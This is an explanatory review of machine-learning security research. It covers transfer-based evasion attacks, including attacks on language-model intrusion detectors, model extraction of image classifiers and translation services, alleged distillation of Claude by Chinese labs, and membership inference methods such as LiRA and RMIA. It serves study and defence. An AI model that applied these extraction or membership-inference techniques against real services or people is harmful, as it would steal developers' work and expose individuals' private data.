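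The surrogate was another tree-based model, XGBoost. Li let the attacker change only features that a sender controls directly, such as the number of bytes sent, and froze the rest, such as the size of the reply. The table gives the average success rate of a gradient-based attack, meaning the share of correctly classified records that the target misclassified after the change.

| Public dataset | Language models | LightGBM | Neural network |
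|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The neural network's results show that a surrogate's agreement with the target on unaltered records can be a poor guide to how well attacks will work. The surrogate agreed with the neural network on 81% to 88% of these records and with the language models on 25% to 68%, yet the attacks fooled the language models far more often. Two models can agree on nearly every ordinary input and still have gradients that point in different directions. For example, if most spam contains both the word "winner" and exclamation marks, a filter that relies on the word will usually agree with one that relies on the exclamation marks, even though their gradients differ.

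The search method also mattered. Li tried a greedy attack, which repeatedly changes whichever single feature has the most effect on the surrogate. Against the language models on RT-IoT2022, it succeeded about 0.5% of the time, whereas the gradient-based attack, which changes many features at once, reached 54%. The greedy attack did better in only one comparison, against LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, where the surrogate and target agreed on 98% of records. An attacker can exploit the peculiarities of a surrogate that is a nearly exact copy of the target, but spreading the changes over many features is safer when the copy is rough.

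The high rates for language models overstate how much the surrogate helps. Li tested this by making random changes of the same size. On RT-IoT2022, random changes fooled one language model 45.2% of the time, and changes guided by the surrogate fooled it 60.7% of the time, so about three quarters of that success required no surrogate or data. When Li gave the model the same records in a different text format, random changes worked at least as well as guided ones.

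Some of the successes would also be of little use to an intruder. Li counts any wrong answer as a success, including mistaking one kind of attack for another, and any reply from a language model that matches none of the permitted labels. The altered records might not describe traffic that could occur, because the method does not keep related features consistent or check that an attack would still work. On one dataset, rounding packet counts and similar features to whole numbers lowered the success rate by 22% to 26% for the larger changes.

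### The choice of surrogate

The largest body of results is on image classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts more than a hundred published transfer attacks into a common framework. In most of its tests, the attacker prepares images on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and may change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The test images come from a set of 1,000 compatible with ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs.

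A basic gradient attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images, but the same images fooled the two target models far less often. The success rate was 36.5% on VGG-16, which like ResNet-50 is a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small filters), and 7.5% on ViT, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

Attackers can narrow the gap by making the search less sensitive to the surrogate's quirks. One method, which corrects each step using the average gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, raised the rates to 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on ViT. Other methods failed to beat established ones when Wang, Ge and colleagues tested them under the same conditions, which suggests some of the original comparisons were unfair.

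The way the attacker trains the surrogate can matter as much as its design. *Defense That Attacks*, by Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), studies adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. The researchers trained standard and adversarial versions of 36 model designs, then picked eight surrogates and sixteen targets from these. The table shows the share of 2,000 altered images that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

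| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks against both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on similar features. An attacker could therefore produce stronger attacks from the same auxiliary dataset by adversarially training the surrogate, a technique normally used for defense. Comparing the two columns with each other is less reliable, because the figures include images that a target would have misclassified without any attack.

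### Do laboratory tests exaggerate transfer?

Alecci and colleagues' criticism of shared datasets applies to much of this evidence. Biggio and colleagues drew the surrogate's and target's files from the same pool of 1,000. Li's surrogate was trained on the same portion of each benchmark as LightGBM and the neural network. In the image tests, the attacker's and victim's models had all learned to recognise ImageNet's categories. Models that learn from the same examples can pick up the same accidental patterns, which would make attacks transfer more easily.

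In the two malware tests, attacks still worked when the attacker used separate files, which suggests that this is not the full explanation. Kaspersky's attacks using surrogate models did about as well as attacks with full access to the network. Šrndić and Laskov's less informed attacker came within five points of the one who had PDFrate's training data. But malware may be a favourable case, because the same malicious programs circulate among many victims and people who collect them separately are likely to end up with similar collections. On images, Alecci and colleagues found that mismatches between attacker and victim made attacks less successful.

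Li fine-tuned only some of the language models on the benchmark data, so comparing them also tests whether sharing data helps the attacker. On RT-IoT2022, the attack fooled the two fine-tuned models 58.9% and 47.3% of the time, and four models without fine-tuning between 42.4% and 71.1% of the time. Sharing the data gave the attacker no consistent advantage, but this is weak evidence about transfer in general because random changes were also very effective against one of these models.

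Besides shared data, a loose limit on distortion can inflate an attack's measured success rate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the usual limit of 16 steps per colour value allows so much distortion that a classifier may fail because the image has become hard to read. If any wrong answer counts as a success, these failures would raise the success rate even if the surrogate and the target had no weakness in common. They recommend a limit of 4 steps, and they count only images that every model compared classified correctly beforehand. They also test whether the attacker can make the target give one particular wrong answer, which random damage is unlikely to do. When they combined that requirement with the 4-step limit, most attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time.

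Some attacks still succeed under the stricter tests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied purifiers, programs that try to clean an image before it reaches a classifier. With a limit of 4 steps, images prepared against one purifier got through others 80.4% of the time on average. But the surrogate and target systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, so the attacker had an exact copy of half the target. The result is about how much purifiers have in common, and it doesn't measure how often an attacker who starts from a similar dataset would succeed.

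Nearly all these experiments also attack a classifier that doesn't change. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) describe how spammers and filter designers keep responding to each other. Spammers write "cheap" as "che4p", the designers retrain the filter on the new messages, and "che4p" becomes a sign of spam. In 2006, spammers began putting their text into images, and designers responded by extracting the text and later by analysing the images themselves. A spammer with last year's archive can build a good surrogate of last year's filter, but some of the weaknesses it reveals may already be gone.

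## How does similar data help an attacker copy a model?

The spammer wanted a surrogate only to find messages that would get past the provider's filter. A rival email provider might want to run the surrogate as its own filter. The original filter learned from years of users marking messages as spam, and the rival can get much of the benefit without those users. The rival sends the original filter many emails, records each verdict and trains a model on the emails and verdicts. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing.

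The rival's emails don't need to be labeled in advance, because the target filter supplies the labels, so an unsorted archive is as useful as one that experts have sorted. The emails' content still matters, because the rival learns little about how the filter handles fake invoices from how it classifies newsletters.

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, express the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. If *f*(*x*) is the class the target chooses for an input *x*, and *f̂*(*x*) is the copy's choice, the attacker wants to

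minimise P(*f̂*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) for *x* drawn from *p*,

where *p* is the distribution of the victim's data. The attacker can't draw from *p*, so they train the copy to agree with the target on inputs from some other distribution, *q*. Each of these inputs costs at least one query. If *q* is close to *p*, the attacker wastes fewer queries on inputs that have little to do with the victim's task.

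Researchers judge a copied model by its accuracy on the victim's task or by its fidelity. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, defines fidelity as the similarity between the copy's predictions and the victim model's. A competitor mostly cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to use the copy to prepare evasion attacks needs fidelity.

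### Copying image classifiers with public photographs

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) tested an attacker who doesn't know the victim's data or even what the model's classes mean. The researchers trained four target models, each of which returned a score for every class. The attacker sent each target 60,000 photographs, picked at random from one of two public collections, and trained a copy on the scores. The first collection was the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet challenge, which cover 1,000 categories, and the second was 550,000 images from OpenImages, which gathers photographs from Flickr.

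The table shows how often the targets and copies were correct on the victim's test images. The figures in brackets are the share of the target's classes that also appear in the public collection.

| Target's task | Target | Copy using the target's training images | Copy using ImageNet | Copy using OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% (42%) | 73.6% (44%) |
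| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% (1%) | 65.6% (0.5%) |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% (15%) | 69.9% (6%) |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% (0%) | 47.0% (0%) |

Class overlap between the attacker's dataset and the target's training data was a poor predictor of the copy's quality. ImageNet shares only 1% of the bird classes, yet the copy trained on its photographs was almost as accurate as the one trained on the target's own bird pictures. OpenImages has fewer of the indoor scenes than ImageNet but produced the better copy of the indoor-scene model.

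The bird result also shows that better-matched data reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. The victim had only about 6,000 training images, and the attacker who used ImageNet sent ten times that many queries but still ended up slightly behind.

A bird classifier given a photograph of a sofa still returns 200 scores, which depend on the shapes and colours it uses to tell birds apart. This is probably why unrelated pictures help an attacker copy it. When Orekondy and colleagues had the object classifier return only the most likely class, the copy kept 76% to 84% of its original accuracy. With the five highest scores, it kept 96%.

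The medical copy reached 82% of the target's accuracy with ImageNet photographs, but that figure overstates how well it did. The test set had equal numbers of images in five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The copy achieved about 73% of the target's improvement over guessing.

The copies also had a head start because both they and the targets began as networks already trained on ImageNet, which was one of the two sources of queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested the attack again, with an attacker who also started from public pre-trained networks. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that the attack in this second test worked well even when the copy had a different architecture from the victim's, provided both the victim and the attacker used pre-trained networks.

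### Choosing which images to send

An attacker who pays for each query wants to avoid sending irrelevant images, such as dog pictures to a bird classifier. Orekondy and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive strategy, in which the attacker groups images by their public labels and sends a few from each group. The attacker then sends more images from the groups that the target classifies confidently. Shokri and colleagues also used the target's confidence to guide their search for synthetic records. In some of Orekondy and colleagues' tests, the attacker also favoured images that the target assigned to classes it had rarely predicted, or that the copy got wrong.

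The adaptive strategy saved many queries when the attacker's collection contained the victim's own images. In this test, the collection combined the training images of all four targets with the two public collections, for a total of 2.2 million images. A random sample of 60,000 images, which would include only about 160 of the 6,000 bird pictures, produced a copy of the bird model that was correct 68.3% of the time. By selecting the bird pictures, the adaptive strategy reached the same accuracy with 10,000 queries.

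When the attacker had only public images, the strategy had far fewer useful images to find. It still usually helped a little. One of the larger reductions in queries was on the bird classifier, where an attacker using OpenImages reached 57% accuracy with about two thirds as many queries as random selection needed. On the eye disease model, the strategy did worse than random selection when the attacker used ImageNet, with 44.6% accuracy against 47.7%. That model gave high-confidence predictions for every image, so the attacker couldn't use its confidence to choose better ones.

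Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces. It returned nothing for pictures without a face, so they had to query it with face photographs from OpenImages and a public collection of celebrity photographs. The queries cost $30, and the copies were 76% to 82% as accurate as the service. They had no access to the service's test data, so they built their own test sets from its answers and checked these by hand.

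### When the images are too different

Truong and colleagues got much worse results with some unrelated images. Their target classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. A copy made by querying the target with pictures from CIFAR-100 reached 93.5%. These pictures were nearly ideal for the attacker because both collections are subsets of the same larger one. The best copy reached only 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with black-and-white handwritten digits.

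The copy also became less accurate as the share of digits blended into the CIFAR-10 images grew. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole datasets that resemblance itself matters.

These results seem to conflict with the successful copying of a bird classifier using photographs of a wide range of subjects that did not include the right birds. The likely explanation is that ImageNet's photographs contain a huge variety of shapes, textures and backgrounds, so almost any image classifier produces varied outputs for them. House numbers vary much less. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that extraction works better when the attacker's dataset is more complex than the victim's and generally worse when it is simpler.

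The difficulty of the victim's task matters too. When Truong and colleagues attacked a model that reads house numbers, a copy trained on the victim's answers to random inputs was still correct more than 84% of the time. Resemblance to the victim's training data matters least when the task is simple, or when the attacker has a broad collection of data and can make many queries.

Some extraction experiments cannot detect these differences because they draw the attacker's and the target's data from the same dataset, as did the evasion tests that Alecci and colleagues criticised. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) gives 60% of each dataset to the target and 20% to the attacker, and keeps the rest for testing. One of the attacks it runs on this split is Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy and colleagues designed for an attacker without data from the target's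 dataset.

### Extraction without real data

Truong and colleagues also showed that an attacker can copy a model without a dataset. The attacker trains a second model, a generator, to turn random noise into images, and sends the images to the target. The attacker then trains the copy to match the target's outputs, while training the generator to produce images on which the outputs of the copy and the target differ. As the copy improves, the generator has to produce new images on which they differ.

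To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how a small change to an image would affect the target's output. They can't inspect the target's internals, so they estimate this by sending slightly altered versions of the image, each of which requires another query.

The copy of the house-number model reached 99% of its target's accuracy after 2 million queries. The CIFAR-10 copy took 20 million queries to reach 92% of its target's accuracy. Its own accuracy was about 88%, still lower than that of the copy made with CIFAR-100.

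According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), attacks without public data generally need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets, which uses public data, needs thousands. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image recognition services at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries. At that price, 60,000 queries cost at most $120 and 20 million cost at least $20,000.

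The gap may be shrinking. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports an attack that uses no real data, performs about as well as earlier ones, and needs about a hundredth of the queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that these attacks no longer apply only to images. It describes one that uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to help create queries for models that handle text or several kinds of input. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of real pictures, so an attacker who uses it still benefits indirectly from public data.

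### Copying translation services

Text is a good test of extraction because unlabelled sentences are free and professional translations are expensive. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, first copied translation models they had trained themselves, so they could control how much the attacker's sentences differed from the victim's. They measured quality in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

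The target model translated German into English. It was trained on transcripts of TED talks and scored 34.6 on other talks. A copy trained on the target's translations of the same sentences scored 34.4. When the attacker instead used text from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, the copy scored 33.9 but needed three times as many sentences. A copy that also used a different architecture still scored 33.8.

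The copies also resembled the target in their choice of words. Wallace and colleagues measured this by scoring one model's translations with another's as the reference. The copy made with parliamentary text scored 67.7 against its target, while two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. Learning from the target's answers thus brought the copy closer to the target than training on the same data would have.

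Wallace and colleagues then copied the live English-to-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They queried the services with about 4.5 million English sentences from WMT14, a public dataset for a translation competition. They compared each service's scores on the dataset's training and test portions to check that the service had not been trained on this data. The table compares the services with their copies.

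| Service | News: original | News: copy | Talks: original | Talks: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

The queries had come from news, so the copies lost slightly more quality on talks, but the difference was less than half a point.

Nepali-to-English translation shows more clearly how much the victim's answers help an attacker. Google's service scored 22.1, far above the 15.1 of the best public system. Wallace and colleagues queried it with about 100,000 sentences from the Nepali Wikipedia and two million from a public archive of web pages, and their copy scored 22.0. Only the translations had to come from Google, because the sentences were already public.

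Sending the 4.5 million English sentences through the official interfaces would have cost $12,803 at Google or $6,000 at Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that collecting the answers from a free demonstration page would cost about $10 in computing. These figures exclude the cost of training the copy.

The researchers also used the copies to find errors in the live services. In one test, they changed about a tenth of each English sentence so that a copy would translate a chosen word as its opposite. This worked on the copies for 77% to 88% of sentences. Of the sentences that worked on a copy, 22% also worked on Google, 12% on Bing and 23% on Systran.

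For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary translation model on WMT14's human translations. Attacks prepared on that model transferred to Google's system 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks prepared on the copy. Both models had learned from the same English sentences, so the copy's higher rate came from training on Google's translations. These rates date from April 2020. The researchers reported the errors to all three companies.

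### Language models and the distillation dispute

Developers also commonly use distillation, which means training a less capable model on a stronger one's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own products. A competitor who does this without permission follows the same technical steps. There is little independent evidence about how well this works on commercial language models. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* notes that extraction research has extended to large language models, but finds the work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. Much of the recent information comes from companies that say competitors have copied them.

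In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its Claude models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

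OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and others that month, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies allege that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that DeepSeek used it to train its R1 and V3 models.

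The agencies' advisory gives the allegation official support, but it is not an independent experiment and may rely partly on information from the American companies. Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges does not show how much an accused company's model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two, which only the accused companies have the means to do.

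None of these accounts traces the prompts to a public dataset, though they could have come from one. The Hacker News describes the prompts as "carefully crafted" to extract particular capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that they were highly repetitive and narrowly focused, whereas broad collections worked best on image classifiers. The prompts were perhaps narrower because these companies already had capable models and wanted only certain skills, such as coding and using software tools.

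Later allegations involve a different source of prompts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories diverted their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of news coverage, adds that some laboratories gave Claude users' conversations with the laboratories' own models, or bought transcripts from companies that resell access. It reports that one campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges.

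If these claims are true, the attackers had little need for public data. A company with its own chatbot already has a record of its customers' requests, which probably resemble Claude's normal traffic more closely than a public dataset would.

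## How does membership inference use similar data?

Suppose a clinic that treats only alcohol addiction trains a model that uses age, weight and other routine measurements to predict whether a patient has high blood pressure. The clinic keeps its records private but lets other doctors query the model. An employer has the results of a job applicant's health check, which covers the same measurements and doesn't mention alcohol. If the employer can work out that the clinic trained its model on the applicant's record, it learns that the applicant was a patient there.

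Shokri and colleagues separate membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If the clinic's model shows that heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, this applies to the applicant whether or not they visited the clinic, and any useful model would reveal it. Membership inference concerns the extra risk people take when they let someone train a model on their data. The employer must already have the record and learns only whether the clinic used it. Most experiments give the attacker an exact copy, including the correct label. A health check from a different week would differ slightly from the clinic's record, which would probably make the attack harder.

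### Why high confidence can mislead

Training adjusts a model to give a higher score to the right answer for each training example. Researchers usually measure the error as a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is that score. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a score of 0.5 gives about 0.69.

The simplest attack labels a record a member if the target's loss on it is below a threshold. Even this attack benefits from similar data, because the attacker can choose the threshold by measuring the target's loss on known non-members.

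Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested an attack that uses low loss as a sign of membership. They ran it on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, with the other half as non-members, and it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. Among the 1% with the highest losses, none were members. The attack could therefore identify some non-members, but it couldn't confidently identify any members.

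High confidence alone is an unreliable sign that a model was trained on a record, because some examples are easy for any model. A slim 20-year-old with excellent test results probably has normal blood pressure, and a clinic's model will confidently predict this whether or not it was trained on that person's record. High confidence is evidence of membership only if it is higher than it would have been without the record in the training data. The attacker can't retrain the clinic's model without the record to check, but they can train other models on similar data and examine their confidence instead.

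### Learning the signal from shadow models

In Shokri and colleagues' attack, the attacker draws many training sets from the auxiliary dataset and trains a shadow model on each. An attacker who doesn't know the target's model type but knows which cloud service the victim used can train the shadow models with the same service.

The attacker runs each shadow model on its own training examples and on an equal number of examples held out of its training set, then labels the resulting scores "in" or "out". They pool the labeled scores from all the shadow models and use them to train another classifier, the attack model, to tell the two groups apart. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each of the target's classes because typical scores vary from class to class. Finally, the attacker sends the target the record being tested and gives the resulting scores to the attack model,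 which estimates the probability that the record was in the target's training set.

The attack relies on models responding to their training examples in similar ways when they are trained similarly on similar data. The researchers used 10 shadow models for hospital stays, 20 for shopping histories and 100 for small images. More shadow models give the attack model more examples to learn from, but training each one takes more computing.

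The attack's success depended heavily on the target. When Google's service sorted shoppers into two styles instead of 100, the attack's precision fell from 0.935 to 0.505, barely better than guessing. Both targets classified nearly all their training records correctly, but the two-class target was right on 98% of new records and the 100-class target on only 66%. A model that does much better on its training data than on new data is overfitted, and the attack exploits this difference. On a census task where the target did about equally well on training data and new data, precision was 0.503.

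Overfitting only partly explained the attack's success. On the same shopping data, one model built with Amazon's service was more overfitted than Google's, yet the attack's median precision across classes was lower on the Amazon model (0.84) than on Google's (0.94).

Later work questioned whether the attack needed to be so complex. *ML-Leaks* (2018) replaced the many shadow models with one, but still assumed that the attacker had data from the target's training distribution. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a simple threshold came "surprisingly close" to the accuracy of the full shadow-model attack, though accuracy turned out to be a poor way to compare these attacks.

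### Counting false accusations

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with average accuracy using two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously harms anyone's privacy.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many people an attack wrongly labels as members. Against the model with 100 shopping styles, Shokri and colleagues' attack found 99.4% of members, but its precision implies that it also mislabeled about 7% of non-members. If the addiction clinic trained its model on 1,000 of a city's 101,000 residents, an attack with the same rates would correctly label 994 patients as members and mislabel about 6,900 other people, so only about one in eight of the people it labeled as members would be one.

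Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Researchers set a strict limit on the FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and report the highest TPR the attack achieves within that limit. If the attack tested 100,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% would mean wrongly labeling about 100 of them as members. Unlike precision, these two rates don't depend on what share of the tested people are members, which an attacker usually doesn't know.

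Judging attacks by how many members they found at a low false-positive rate, instead of by overall accuracy, changed which ones looked strong. On CIFAR-10, an older method that singled out unusual images was right only 53.5% of the time, against 59.4% for the simple loss threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the older method found 2.2% of members, while the threshold found almost none.

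### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack) to do well on this measure. It estimates how unusual the target's score is for a particular record, instead of learning one rule for a whole class.

The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of the auxiliary dataset, adding the record to half of the training sets and leaving it out of the rest. They then note the score *p* that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label. These scores bunch up near 0 or 1, so the attacker spreads them out with the logit transform:

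*φ*(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A score of 0.95 becomes about 3, and 0.993 becomes about 5. Carlini and colleagues found that the transformed scores approximately follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which has only two parameters, its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The attacker fits one curve to the "in" models, which were trained with the record, and another to the "out" models, which were not. If *s* is the target's transformed score for the record, the likelihood ratio is

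*Λ* = *N*(*s*; *μ*in, *σ*in²) / *N*(*s*; *μ*out, *σ*out²),

where *N* is the height of the bell curve at *s*. The attacker accuses the record if *Λ* is above a threshold.

For example, suppose the applicant's record gets a mean score of 3 from the "out" models and 5 from the "in" models, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target gives it 5, which is at the peak of the "in" curve and two standard deviations above the mean of the "out" curve. This score is therefore about 7.4 times as likely if the clinic used the record as if it did not (a likelihood ratio of *e*²).

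The result multiplies the odds that the applicant is a patient by 7.4, so the final probability depends on how likely that was before the test. If the employer had thought the chances were even, the probability would rise from 50% to about 88%. If only one applicant in a hundred is a patient of the clinic, it would rise from 1% to about 7%.

A different record could get the same score of 5 from the target and reveal almost nothing. If the "out" models gave it a mean of 5 and the "in" models a mean of 5.2, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.98. This happens with easy examples like the healthy 20-year-old.

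An attacker who knows all the records of interest in advance can put each one in half of the training sets and use the same shadow models for every record. But if another applicant's record arrives later, the attacker has to train new models that include it. LiRA's offline variant avoids this by using only "out" models, which the attacker can train before knowing whom they will investigate.

Offline LiRA calculates how often a model trained without the record would give it a score at least as high as the target's. In the example, this probability, or p-value, is about 0.023. An attacker who accepted an FPR of 0.1% would not label the applicant a member, because that would require a score of about 6.1, which only about 14% of models trained on the record would reach. An attack with a low FPR therefore misses many members, even when membership raises their scores substantially.

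The table shows results from Carlini and colleagues for the full version of LiRA and two older attacks. The researchers used 256 shadow models, and each image was in the training data for half of them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
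| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA was only a few points more accurate than the other attacks but far better at finding members with few false positives. Part of this gain came from sending the target 18 versions of each image, flipped or slightly shifted, because models often train on such variations. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 5.6% of members using only the original image, and its offline variant found 7.1% using all 18 versions.

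Individual records vary widely around these averages. Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed an image is by the distance between its two curves, |*μ*in − *μ*out| / (*σ*in + *σ*out). This distance would be 1 for the applicant's record, but it was close to 0 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When they added 1,000 images with random, usually wrong, labels to the training data, those images were much more exposed, because a model can only get such an example right by memorising it. The applicant would therefore be at greater risk if their measurements were unusual for someone with their blood pressure.

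Most of these experiments drew the training sets for the target and shadow models from the same pool, so the sets partly overlapped. Using a larger image dataset, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the sets shared no examples. The data's distribution did matter, as the TPR fell when the shadow models' data came from a different source.

LiRA also needs many shadow models. Its performance improved little beyond 64 but fell quickly below that, because a few points give a poor estimate of a bell curve's width. With fewer models, it is better to estimate one standard deviation for all members and one for all non-members. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR model in six minutes, so 256 models would take about 26 hours. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports about 142 hours for LiRA on CIFAR-10 using one A100, a powerful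 graphics processor. That paper attacked a different type of network, which may explain some of the difference.

### Comparing the record with other people's

An attacker who can't train hundreds of shadow models can get more information from the auxiliary data. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) does this with a method called RMIA (robust membership inference attack). For each record, the attacker divides the target model's score for the correct label by an estimate of the score that models in general give it. The estimate comes from one or more shadow models. In the offline version, none of these was trained on the record, so the attacker raises their average score to allow for the lack of models that were.

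The attacker then calculates the same ratio for many population samples, which are random examples from the population that are not in the target's training set. RMIA's membership score is the share of these samples for which the record's ratio is at least *γ* times the sample's ratio, where the attacker chooses *γ*.

Suppose the target gives the applicant's record a score of 0.95 and the estimate is 0.76, for a ratio of 1.25. For one of the population samples, the target's score is 0.82 and the estimate is 0.80, for a ratio of 1.025, so the applicant's record beats it. If *γ* is 1 and the attacker labels records as members only when they beat 99% of the samples, the attacker should wrongly label about 1% of non-members as members.

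The table compares the TPR of offline RMIA and offline LiRA at an FPR of 0.01% in Zarifzadeh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

| Shadow models | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 2.91% |
| 127 | 1.37% | 4.18% |

RMIA with two models did better than LiRA with 127 models. It also didn't need many population samples. In a separate test with 254 shadow models, 250 samples gave almost the same true positive rate as 25,000, although using 25,000 helped the attack rank members above non-members overall.

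These figures for offline LiRA are much lower than Carlini and colleagues' results suggest. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the original code and note that other researchers also failed to reproduce the offline attack's published strength. Du and colleagues later measured a TPR of 0.94% at an FPR of 0.1%, where Carlini and colleagues had reported 7.1%. The two studies used different networks and data splits, but offline LiRA may be considerably weaker than it first appeared.

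### Learning a threshold from non-members

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses no shadow models. The attacker collects examples that the victim did not train on and records the target model's score for each. If the victim used only a small fraction of the population, a random sample from it is enough, since the sample is likely to contain few members.

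The attacker then uses quantile regression to train a model that predicts, from an example's features, a threshold score that only a small share *α* of comparable non-members would exceed. For *α* = 1%, training penalises the model 0.99 for every point by which its threshold is below an example's score and 0.01 for every point by which it is above. This pushes the threshold up until only about 1% of non-members exceed it. The model would set a high threshold for the healthy 20-year-old because similar non-members also score highly. The attacker labels anyone whose score exceeds the threshold predicted for them as a member.

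This attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model the target is. LiRA tolerates small errors in guessing the target's design, but Bertran and colleagues found that it can be much less effective when the shadow models are very different from the target.

Quantile regression did best on ImageNet, where it had hundreds of thousands of non-members to learn from. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its precision was 99.6%, compared with 98.7% for LiRA with eight shadow models. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, quantile regression found about 28% of members and LiRA about 8%. On CIFAR-10, with only 25,000 non-members, quantile regression had a precision of 64.5%, compared with 83.2% for LiRA with only two shadow models.

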